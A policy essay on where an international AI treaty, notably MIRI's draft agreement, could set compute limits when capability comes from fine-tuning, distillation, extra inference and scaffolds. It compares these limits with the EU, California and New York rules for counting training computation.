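# Where a treaty could draw the line on prohibited AI development when capability comes from fine-tuning, distillation, inference and scaffolds

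## How AI systems gain capability, and why treaty proposals began with large training runs

Researchers and campaigners have proposed several international agreements that would ban or limit the development of the most capable AI systems, but none is in force. Each proposal has to define what it forbids. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals made from 2023 onwards and found that most would regulate any model whose training took more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions and multiplications.

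That definition fits the way developers built the leading systems of the early 2020s, each with one very large training run. It fits less well when a developer trains an existing model further, trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, runs a model for longer on each question, or builds software around a model. These methods differ in whether they change the model and in where they use computation, and both differences matter for drawing a legal line.

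### From pre-training to scaffolds

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and an architecture that determines how they combine. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. This computation runs as one long job on thousands of chips. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of all training computation when the European Union drafted its AI Act.

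Any training after pre-training counts as post-training. Fine-tuning, for instance, continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a collection of good answers to legal questions. It changes the model's parameters but usually takes only around 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training, according to Heim and Koessler (2024) in *Training Compute Thresholds*. The largest share they knew of was about 14 per cent, excluding one small robotics model. The company that fine-tunes a model is often not the one that built it, and many developers may fine-tune the same base model.

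A reinforcement learning run also changes the model's parameters. The model generates many attempts at a task such as a mathematics problem, a checking program or a second model (a "reward model") scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of the computation therefore goes into generating text, and some goes into reward models. Developers use these runs mainly to train models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimated that computation for this reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Growth that fast cannot continue once reasoning training uses as much computation as everything else, because both draw on the same stock of chips, but by then pre-training would no longer dominate the total.

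In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger and stronger. Only the student's parameters change. The process requires computation to train the teacher, generate its outputs, and train the student. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

After training, a model's parameters stay fixed. Running the model to get outputs is called inference. A single request uses very little computation compared with a training run, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, points out that all the requests to a widely used system can together use several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more computation than training did. Users can also get better answers with more inference, by having the model write out a longer chain of reasoning or by asking the same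 question many times and keeping the best result.

A scaffold is the software around the model. It may supply a web browser or a code editor, keep notes from one step to the next, retry after failures, or run several copies of the model on parts of one job. Scaffolding doesn't change the model's parameters either. The scaffold needs hardly any computation, and the extra computation comes from additional calls to the model. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, a product that makes Anthropic's general-purpose model a much better programming assistant.

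### Two estimates

Two short formulas from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) give the approximate cost of most of this:

Training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Inference computation ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

The 2 comes from the forward pass, in which each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how the error would change if the parameters changed. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains that this takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because the algorithm has to compute gradients for both the weights and the inputs. The backward pass therefore adds about four operations per parameter per token, bringing the total to about six.

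Pre-training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, FLOP. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one NVIDIA A100 chip running at its full rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so the run would occupy about 32,000 chips for a week, or 3,200 for ten weeks. It would take longer in practice because real clusters fall short of the rated speed. Fine-tuning the same model on another 100 billion tokens would add 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1 per cent of the pre-training compute.

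At 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, the model uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. It would have to write 30 billion such answers before inference used as much compute as pre-training. If a user instead has it make 1,000 attempts at one hard problem, each 100,000 tokens long, the total is 2 × 10^19 FLOP. That is 100,000 times the compute for the short answer, but still only 1/300,000 of the compute for the training run.

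Distillation is odder still. Suppose a 10-billion-parameter student model is trained on a trillion tokens generated by the 100-billion-parameter model. Training the student takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating those tokens takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than three times as much, and training the teacher took 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A rule that counted only the student's training run would cover about 1 per cent of the computation on which the student depends.

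The formulas leave out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* treats this work as minor when the text has far fewer tokens than twelve times the model's width (the number of values it uses to represent each token). For a width of 12,000, the omitted work equals the counted work at about 144,000 tokens, so very long chains of reasoning take more computation than the simple estimate.

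### Why regulators chose training computation

A developer chooses the number of parameters and training tokens while planning a run, and so knows roughly how much compute the run will use before it starts. A ban can hardly do without this advance estimate. The main alternative is to test what a model can do, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that tests give reliable results only once the model exists. By then the developer has already built what the ban was meant to prevent.

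Large runs also need many expensive chips. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run, using a rental price they called rather optimistic. Whole projects cost more, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that GPT-4 had cost "much more" than $100 million to develop. A threshold at this level does not affect universities and small firms. It also applies to a physical resource. Scholefield and colleagues cite an earlier description of computation as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", and Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, observes that many proposals assume frontier training needs large clusters that authorities can find. The price barrier is falling, however, because the computation that a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every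 2.1 years.

The remaining reason is that training computation has tracked capability. Researchers have found by experiment that prediction error falls as training computation increases, in regularities called scaling laws, and lower error tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. Heim and Koessler call training computation a "very crude proxy" for risk, because computation correlates only loosely with error, error with capability, and capability with risk.

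Better algorithms further weaken the link between training compute and capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports estimates that algorithmic progress has the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. If that rate held, a training run could match one with sixteen times its budget from three years earlier. Regulators accept such flaws partly because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes, imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and communicate, and companies can more easily predict how they will apply.

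### Thresholds that trigger duties, and thresholds that forbid

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The model's provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The provider may contest the presumption with evidence about the model's actual capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

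California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and sets a higher threshold of 10^26 operations. Like the EU's, this threshold counts some later training, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers above it must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) noted in November 2026 that the state's law sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

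Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, instead drafted a treaty under which states would prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would have to show that they followed appropriate safeguards. The invented model above, at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, would fall below both the European systemic-risk line and the Californian one, but it would be illegal to possess under Miotti's draft.

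Miotti's draft reverses the advice that supporters of compute thresholds gave domestic regulators. It prohibits developing models above a line set at a tenth of the EU's threshold, whereas Heim and Koessler wanted thresholds used only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination. They argued that a crude measure should trigger lighter and less final requirements, and that, other things equal, stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for international agreements generally begin to regulate at lower levels than domestic law, with thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, but that only some add a higher line above which nobody may develop a model. Tolga Bilge's proposal puts that line at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold.

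Miotti's draft treats advanced AI as a danger on the scale of nuclear war, and on that view, setting the line too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. But a low line also covers small models. European Commission experts worked with eight reference models of 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives their training computation as 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. All eight would fall in Miotti's regulated band, and the largest would be just below his threshold for prohibition.

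### What the measure misses

Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training computation, because scaling laws described pre-training, fine-tuning added little to the total, and re-measuring every fine-tuned copy would be impractical. They also acknowledged that improvements after pre-training could raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation. On that estimate, an improved model pre-trained with 10^24 FLOP could match an unimproved one trained with 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP. This is tolerable when a threshold only selects models for closer examination, because examiners can take the improvements into account, but a prohibition has no second stage in which to do so.

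Reasoning models made the gap more obvious. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which it believes OpenAI built by giving GPT-4o reasoning training that probably used less than 10 per cent of the pre-training computation. GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1-high scored 77 per cent. The comparison is imprecise because o1-high also uses more computation on each answer, and Epoch AI had to guess how the two models are related. But neither the extra training nor the extra inference would have shown up as a large training run.

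Ansari (2026) reviewed the EU, US and UK thresholds in *Beyond Training* and found that none attaches an obligation to inference. Ansari also suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. This estimate is illustrative and not based on a measurement, but it matters a great deal whether it is roughly right.

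Training computation is still a useful measure. Epoch AI itself expects the most capable systems to keep coming from the developers who spend the most on computation, so the measure helps identify which developers to watch. But a prohibition gives developers more reason to work around a threshold than a reporting duty does. A company that only has to file some paperwork at 10^26 FLOP has little reason to redesign its research, while a company or state forbidden to cross 10^24 FLOP has a strong reason to find out how much fine-tuning, distillation and inference can improve a model trained just below that limit.

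People who accept this diagnosis disagree about the remedy. Some would keep a compute ceiling but set it low enough to leave a margin for capability gained by other routes. The example agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 does this, with limits that Rahman gives as 10^24 FLOP for training and 10^23 for fine-tuning. Others would count more of the computation behind a model, so that a student model's total included its teacher's computation. Another approach is to prohibit dangerous capabilities however a developer obtained them, and Miotti's draft includes such a clause alongside its compute limits. A treaty could also restrict particular training methods, or the purposes for which owners may use large groups of chips. Some would not prohibit any training runs, and would instead place duties on the developer as an organisation or require notice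 of its plans.

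## A low compute ceiling with a separate cap on post-training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a complete treaty text built around a low ceiling on training computation, with notes on each article. This is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) agreement mentioned above (the "MIRI draft"). The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which Article II defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and a technical body would administer the limits.

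### The three limits

Article IV prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold. A developer who plans a run above 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, must report it in advance, with the code, the data and an estimate of the computation. The run cannot start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have approved it in writing. Developers may carry out smaller runs without reporting them. Post-training has a separate, lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP.

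Article II counts any computational process that optimises a model's parameters as a training run, so the limits apply to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. Post-training means any run that follows a model's pre-training. It also includes any training of an AI created before the agreement took effect, whatever the developer calls it. If a company trained a released model with 100 billion parameters on another trillion tokens of general text, the run would use 6 × 10^23 FLOP, at six operations per parameter per token. The company might call this continued pre-training and claim the 10^24 FLOP limit, but under Article II it would be a prohibited post-training run.

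The draft treaty caps post-training separately because of models that already exist. The paper estimates that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the parameters of many of them. The paper judges that a treaty could not stop people from using these models, so the draft permits their use and tries to prevent large modifications. Without the separate cap, a developer could start from a model well above the Strict Threshold and lawfully add almost another 10^24 FLOP.

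How tightly the cap binds depends on the model. Training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, so the cap is 2 to 2.5 per cent of their training compute. Fine-tuning usually takes about 1 per cent, so it would be lawful for these two models once inspectors had approved it. For a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, 1 per cent exceeds the cap. About 30 such models existed in 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft.

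Under Article II, the draft counts either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit (FP16) equivalent, whichever is higher, so switching to 8-bit numbers (FP8) doesn't reduce the legal total. Without this rule, a developer might argue that an FP8 operation should count as half an operation, because chips can multiply FP8 numbers about twice as fast as FP16 numbers.

### Why the authors limit computation

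Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but they settled for limiting computation because nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before training it, and a dangerous model may be impossible to contain once it exists. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why scaling laws don't make those predictions reliable. A regulator would still have to work out which practical abilities go with a given prediction error, and the laws assume fixed algorithms and data, while both are improving quickly.

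The same ignorance makes the ceiling hard to set, since nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take. The world would lose a great deal of useful AI if the ceiling were too low and could, in MIRI's view, lose everything if it were too high, so MIRI chose a figure below the compute used to train the near-frontier models of 2025. MIRI calls this a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the treaty starts. It is also betting that 10^22 FLOP, the most a developer can use without monitoring, will remain too little even if some people carry on with illegal research.

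A low ceiling has an advantage over a more finely tuned rule because drafters don't need to know exactly how much fine-tuning or extra inference adds, as long as the total stays below the dangerous level. Heim and Koessler cite a 5- to 20-fold gain from later improvements, a figure that comes from 2023 work by Tom Davidson and others. Even with a gain that large, a model at the Strict Threshold would only match unimproved models of a size developers had already built by 2025, and MIRI did not consider that year's frontier models dangerous in the relevant sense.

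Arms control treaties have used numerical caps before. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and Scher and colleagues point out that numbers prevent disputes over what vaguer terms mean. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set its limits below what navies already had, as the MIRI draft does. But the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships, while the MIRI draft lets existing models above its ceiling stay in use. Developers can still distill other models from them, run them inside scaffolds and train them further, up to the cap.

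### What sixteen chips can do

A limit on training requires some limit on unmonitored hardware. Under Article V, any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Owners need not declare smaller groups as long as they don't network them into larger ones, move them between sites to avoid monitoring, or use them for prohibited training.

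Sixteen H100s would take about 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations in FP8 if they did useful work half the time, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. Each H100 performs 989 × 10^12 operations per second in FP16, and FP8 doubles that speed. At half use, sixteen chips perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second, so 10^22 operations take about 632,000 seconds.

| Training computation | Rule above this amount | Time on 16 H100-equivalents |
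|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Report the run and obtain approval | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | No post-training | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | No training | 2 years |

The notes to Article V discuss the top and bottom rows, concluding that people could reach the Monitored Threshold on undeclared chips but would find the Strict Threshold somewhat impractical. MIRI adds that a two-year run would be unprecedentedly long and might be discovered. Neither point addresses the middle row. Someone who owns a lawful, undeclared cluster can reach the post-training cap in about ten weeks. The run would become illegal after the first week because the owner had not reported it, but no inspector would be on site to notice.

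A smaller chip limit would help only a little. The notes mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible revision. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version with the same three FLOP limits, describes 16 as twice the "clearly-safe" number. Eight chips would take 146 days to perform 10^23 FLOP, and extending that to two years would require a limit of 1.6 chips. MIRI concedes that even the existing limit of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

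The draft also limits a cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes, the total for sixteen H100s, which makes the cap somewhat more effective. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, before counting anything else that training has to store. The largest downloadable models would therefore be awkward to retrain on a lawful cluster, but a 30-billion-parameter model would be much easier.

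### Four cases under the draft

Suppose the owner of such a cluster fine-tunes an existing model for seven days, saves the parameters, and starts another seven-day run from them the next morning. Each run uses about 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP, just under the Monitored Threshold. After eleven weeks the model has received more than 10^23 FLOP of new training, and after two years about 10^24. Paragraph 3 of Article IV permits each run without oversight, and the draft contains no clause that adds successive runs together.

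A government that objected could cite Article V, which forbids owners to split up or rotate chips to escape monitoring, but this owner has done neither. It could also cite Article VIII, which restricts research into training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". That might cover a new technique but hardly covers stopping and restarting. The best argument would be that a planned series of runs is a single "computational process" under Article II. That reading is plausible, but the draft gives no test for when one process ends and another begins. A new dataset, a month's pause or a change of owner might each be enough to start a new one. The problem is less serious above 10^22 FLOP, because the inspectors would see every run and could refuse the next one.

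Distillation can also stay under the draft's limits, because the draft counts only the computation used to train the student, not the computation used to train the teacher or generate its examples. The teacher could have been trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP before the agreement, since the draft lets people keep using existing models. A developer could train a student with 10 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of the teacher's output using 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP, and wouldn't have to report it.

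The definitions also set a limit of 10^24 FLOP for a student model trained from scratch, which counts as pre-training, but only 10^23 for one that starts from an existing model. So a developer who wants to copy a teacher's abilities can use ten times as much compute by training a new student. The compute ceiling wouldn't stop such a run, but above 10^22 FLOP the inspectors would see the training data and could withhold approval, or the technical body could leave the technique off its list of permitted methods.

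Article II names reinforcement learning as a form of training, so nobody could claim that it is exempt. But most of the compute may go to generating attempts, which by itself is inference, so it is unclear whether that compute counts. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on the best tenth. Generating the attempts takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and training on the best tenth takes 6 × 10^22. The run is lawful with approval if only the parameter updates count, but if generation counts too, the total is 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice the post-training cap.

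The broader reading seems better, because the updates depend on the attempts and both are part of the process that optimises the parameters. But the draft doesn't settle the question, and a developer could make the narrower reading look plausible by generating the attempts in a separate facility weeks earlier. MIRI accepts that FLOP accounting still has technical ambiguities. It is also unclear what counts as pre-training. Article II allows pre-training to include reinforcement learning if it comes before any adaptation to particular tasks, so the developer of a new model could schedule a long reasoning run early and count it toward the 10^24 FLOP limit.

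A scaffold that changes no parameters isn't training, so none of the three limits applies to it, however much computation it uses. Article II also excludes methods such as prompting from its definition of the methods used to create frontier models. The notes elsewhere say that the ban on research should cover better algorithms for inference, and that the technical body should watch for new prompting methods that make an old AI perform much better. But the draft's response to such methods is to revise the thresholds, and a lower training threshold would do nothing about an old model that has become dangerous because someone wrote better software around it.

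Drafters could fix the rules on successive runs and generated attempts with a few sentences each. Covering scaffolds would require regulating how people use models, which Scher and colleagues say would be more invasive. They defend limiting only training on the grounds that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence much through inference alone. They also say that if a model exists that could cause a catastrophe through inference, a treaty would have to control inference as well as training. The case for limiting only training therefore weakens with each more capable model that developers release before the treaty begins.

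### How fast better algorithms erode the ceiling

A fixed ceiling allows more capability each year as algorithms and data improve, but how much more is very uncertain. Scher and colleagues use a figure of 3× a year, meaning that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. The figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which covered models from 2012 to 2023 and measured only pre-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar figures. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4×, and Gundlach and colleagues derived about 3× from prices for running open models, which is a somewhat different quantity.

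In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put models that had taken different tests on a common scale. They estimated progress at about 6× a year, with a range from 1× (no progress) to 50×. The range is wide partly because they had to estimate how capability rises with computation from only 12 models, all from three generations of Meta's Llama family.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis that MIRI's governance team also published on its site, used a more direct method. For each score on an index of ten benchmarks, it found the least training compute any model had needed to reach that score, and tracked how this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across scores was 16× a year, and a weighted average was about 60×. Results for single scores ranged from 2× to about 30,000×, and some were based on two or three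 models. The author's overall estimate was 20×, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×.

In one of its examples, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, which came out seven and a half months earlier and took about ten times as much training compute. The newer model took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the Strict Threshold, so a developer could lawfully train it from scratch under the MIRI draft. It also writes many more tokens per answer and costs more to run, so part of the apparent gain in training efficiency comes from extra inference.

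Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, raised that problem in the comments and added that newer models are more likely to have had training aimed at the benchmarks. He thought 16× to 60× was too high but agreed that 3× was too low for this kind of progress. He and the author also forecast how much training compute a model would need by 29 September 2026 to match the score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Shah expected about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the author expected 1.9 × 10^23. Under either forecast, a model trained well below the ceiling would match the score of one trained above it within a year.

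Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the whole range of estimates and gives a best guess of about 10× a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 50×. Its author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". He reports a criticism that one of his own papers ignored differences in skill between laboratories, which could make the true rate up to nine times slower than the paper found.

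These estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The highest ones measure catch-up, which is how little compute a later developer needs to reproduce what an existing model can do. Catch-up includes gains from distillation, which the 2024 figure leaves out. It is the right measure for keeping new models below the level of 2025, because the MIRI draft leaves older models available as teachers. It is a poor guide to how much compute the first superintelligence would need, because there is nothing yet to copy. MIRI gives priority to preventing superintelligence and treats keeping new models below the 2025 level as a precaution.

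The table below applies each rate to the draft's limits, assuming that the rate stays constant and is the same for small and large runs. Both assumptions are doubtful.

| Yearly improvement | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after one year | After two years | Time until 10^22 FLOP does the work of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
| 6× | 6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 years |
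| 16× | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 1.7 years |
| 60× | 6 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 1.1 years |

MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after publication. If algorithmic efficiency grew 3× a year, the ceiling would by then allow models somewhat better than DeepSeek-R1. If it grew 16× a year, training at the ceiling after two years would be equivalent to training above California's 10^26 threshold in 2025. MIRI's May 2026 summary of the draft gave the same three limits as in November 2025, although six months of growth at 16× a year would have made the compute allowed under each limit four times as effective.

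Scher and colleagues expected this objection and set the limits low to leave a buffer. Nobody can say how many years the buffer would last, since that depends on the rate of progress and on the unknown amount of compute a superintelligence would need. Scher and colleagues don't think the ceiling is enough by itself, because limiting computation without limiting algorithms would let capability grow through the algorithms. They therefore rely heavily on a ban on research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, though the ban can't undo progress made before it starts.

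Some evidence suggests that a low ceiling would itself slow the erosion. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If many improvements help mainly in larger runs, holding runs at 10^24 FLOP would deny developers part of the benefit. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the Strict Threshold. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, which it attributes more to better data.

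The last defence is to change the thresholds. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately for thirty days, after which the coalition's governing council would have to approve the change. This could keep up with a steady improvement of 3× a year but would work less well for a sudden one. The transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factof about seven, and Scher and colleagues warn that a comparable advance in the use of fine-tuning or inference might come with little notice.

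Lower thresholds also bring back the problem of small clusters. If the Strict Threshold fell threefold each year, the chip limit would also have to fall threefold each year so that a prohibited run still took two years. The limit would drop from 16 chips to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. If the threshold fell 16-fold each year, the limit would drop below two chips in under ten months.

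## Counting all the computation behind a model

Some gaps in the MIRI draft, such as the omission of the computation used to train a teacher model, come from its rule for what counts toward a model's total computation. Several researchers who study domestic law think a compute threshold can still work if the total includes more of what went into the model. But they were considering laws that trigger reports and safety duties, and a counting rule that is good enough for those may not be for a ban.

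### The distillation loophole

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose that developers count all the computation used to develop a system, including data preparation, teacher models and abandoned branches of training. They are most concerned about what they call the "distillation loophole", in which a developer uses little computation to train a student model on a teacher's outputs and reports only the student's training run. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek produced partly by distilling its stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 excludes the computation used to train R1.

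They exempt open models and data that a developer gets for free, because anyone can use these resources and records of their origins are often unreliable. A developer could abuse the exemption by releasing a half-finished model and then building on it, so regulators might still count anything it had released in the previous six months or so. Developers could also leave out from the count work that only reduces risks to society, if they can show that it doesn't make the model more capable.

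Casper and colleagues also want a separate threshold for cost. A developer that buys a closed model's answers knows what it paid for them but may not know how much computation they took.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) instead estimates how much training computation each of most techniques saves, then adjusts the threshold or the total to match. It discusses the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold and the 10^26 FLOP threshold in a US executive order that is no longer in force.

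| Technique | Estimated saving in training computation | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | None given | Count it once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training |
| Reusing a model, for example by distillation | Up to about 10× | Cut the threshold tenfold, or cover every student whose teacher exceeds it |
| Model expansion | 20 to 76 per cent | Cut the threshold to between a half and a fifth |
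| Extra inference | About 100× for 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference | Add the equivalent amount of training |

In model expansion, a developer copies a trained model's parameters into part of a larger network and continues training. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch, so counting only the computation used after the copying underestimates the total that went into it.

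The 15 per cent figure comes from scaling-law experiments in which prediction error varied by about 1 per cent by chance, so a fall of 2 per cent is the smallest clear improvement. If error falls with the 0.15 power of computation, a developer needs 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times as much computation to achieve it. But the figure reflects the smallest gain researchers could detect from more ordinary training, and other kinds of training can improve a model much more with less computation. Based on Epoch AI's estimate, for instance, the 15 per cent rule would exclude the reasoning training behind o1-high.

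Counting inference also creates a legal problem. The amount of inference depends on who is running the model, so the same weights could be below the threshold for one user and above it for another who asks for longer reasoning. A developer couldn't know the total before training, which removes one of the main reasons for using computation as the measure.

### What existing rules count

The EU has the most detailed rule in force. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers checking a model against the 10^25 FLOP threshold to count, as a general rule, all computation that contributed to its capabilities. This includes computation used to generate synthetic data (training material written by a model), unless the data are publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count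 the computation used to generate all 100. If it starts from existing parameters or merges several models, it must also count the computation used to train those parameters.

The Commission's final text does not count evaluations, failed experiments, the training of reward models, or the training of any teacher model used in distillation. Casper and colleagues had supported the earlier draft because, by their account, it counted teacher models and so closed a loophole that the final text leaves open.

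The exception for public data creates another loophole, since a developer can publish the data it generated and then leave the computation used to generate it out of the total. The Commission made the exception because published synthetic text may be impossible to tell apart from other public text.

Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, from the law firm Fenwick, describes another route. A company trains a teacher model with more than 10^25 FLOP, never markets it in the EU, and sells only a student model trained with less compute. The Commission's guidelines may limit this route. They treat a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes essential to a product it provides to others, and a teacher model might fit that description.

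Under the European Commission's one-third test, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third as much computation as training the original. Its duties as a provider ordinarily cover only the modification. The Commission's *General FAQ* calls this a high threshold that most fine-tuning won't meet. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the test doesn't apply to the original provider. Anything the original provider does after pre-training counts as part of the same model and adds to its total computation.

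If the company can't find or estimate the original model's training compute, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the limit is 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP if the company knows that figure but only 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. This is a sensible rule to copy, because a company never gets a higher limit by claiming not to know the figure.

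The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has a shorter rule, which includes in a model's total the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The definition doesn't mention teacher models or synthetic data. A "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computation to meet the 10^26 threshold, so a small firm that fine-tunes a very large open model seems to fall outside the law even though the model's total is above the threshold.

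The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. New York has since amended the Act, so the clause serves here only as an example of drafting. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler used, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, so a clause like this would cover only very large distilled models.

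The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by large AI companies, published recommendations in 2024. Casper and colleagues agree that developers should be able to leave out open resources and use reasonable estimates, but they object that the recommendations also let developers leave out the computation used to train a teacher model.

### One student under different rules

Suppose a developer takes an open model trained with 10^24 FLOP and trains it with another 10^22 FLOP on the outputs of a teacher trained with 10^25 FLOP. The computation needed to generate those outputs depends on the size of both models. If the student has 10 billion parameters and the teacher has 100 billion, 10^22 FLOP will train the student on about 167 billion tokens, and generating those tokens with the teacher will take about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

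| Counting rule | What goes into the total | Total in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Student only | The student's run | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| Student plus data generation | The student's run and the teacher's writing | 4.3 × 10^22 |
| California's SB 53 | The student's run and the open model | 1.01 × 10^24 |
| European Commission, if the data stay private | The student's run, the teacher's writing and the open model | 1.04 × 10^24 |
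| Full ancestry | All of these and the teacher's training | 1.10 × 10^25 |

The largest total is about 1,100 times the smallest. Counting only the student's training puts the run exactly at the level above which the MIRI draft requires approval. Adding data generation puts it above that level but below the draft's post-training cap. If the teacher wrote ten times as much text and the developer kept the best tenth, generation alone would take 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP and exceed the cap. Counting the student's full ancestry brings the total to eleven times the draft's ceiling for any training run.

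The model is far below the relevant threshold in both California and the EU. The developer wouldn't become a provider under the one-third test either, since it added only 1 per cent to the computation used to train the open model, or about 4 per cent including data generation.

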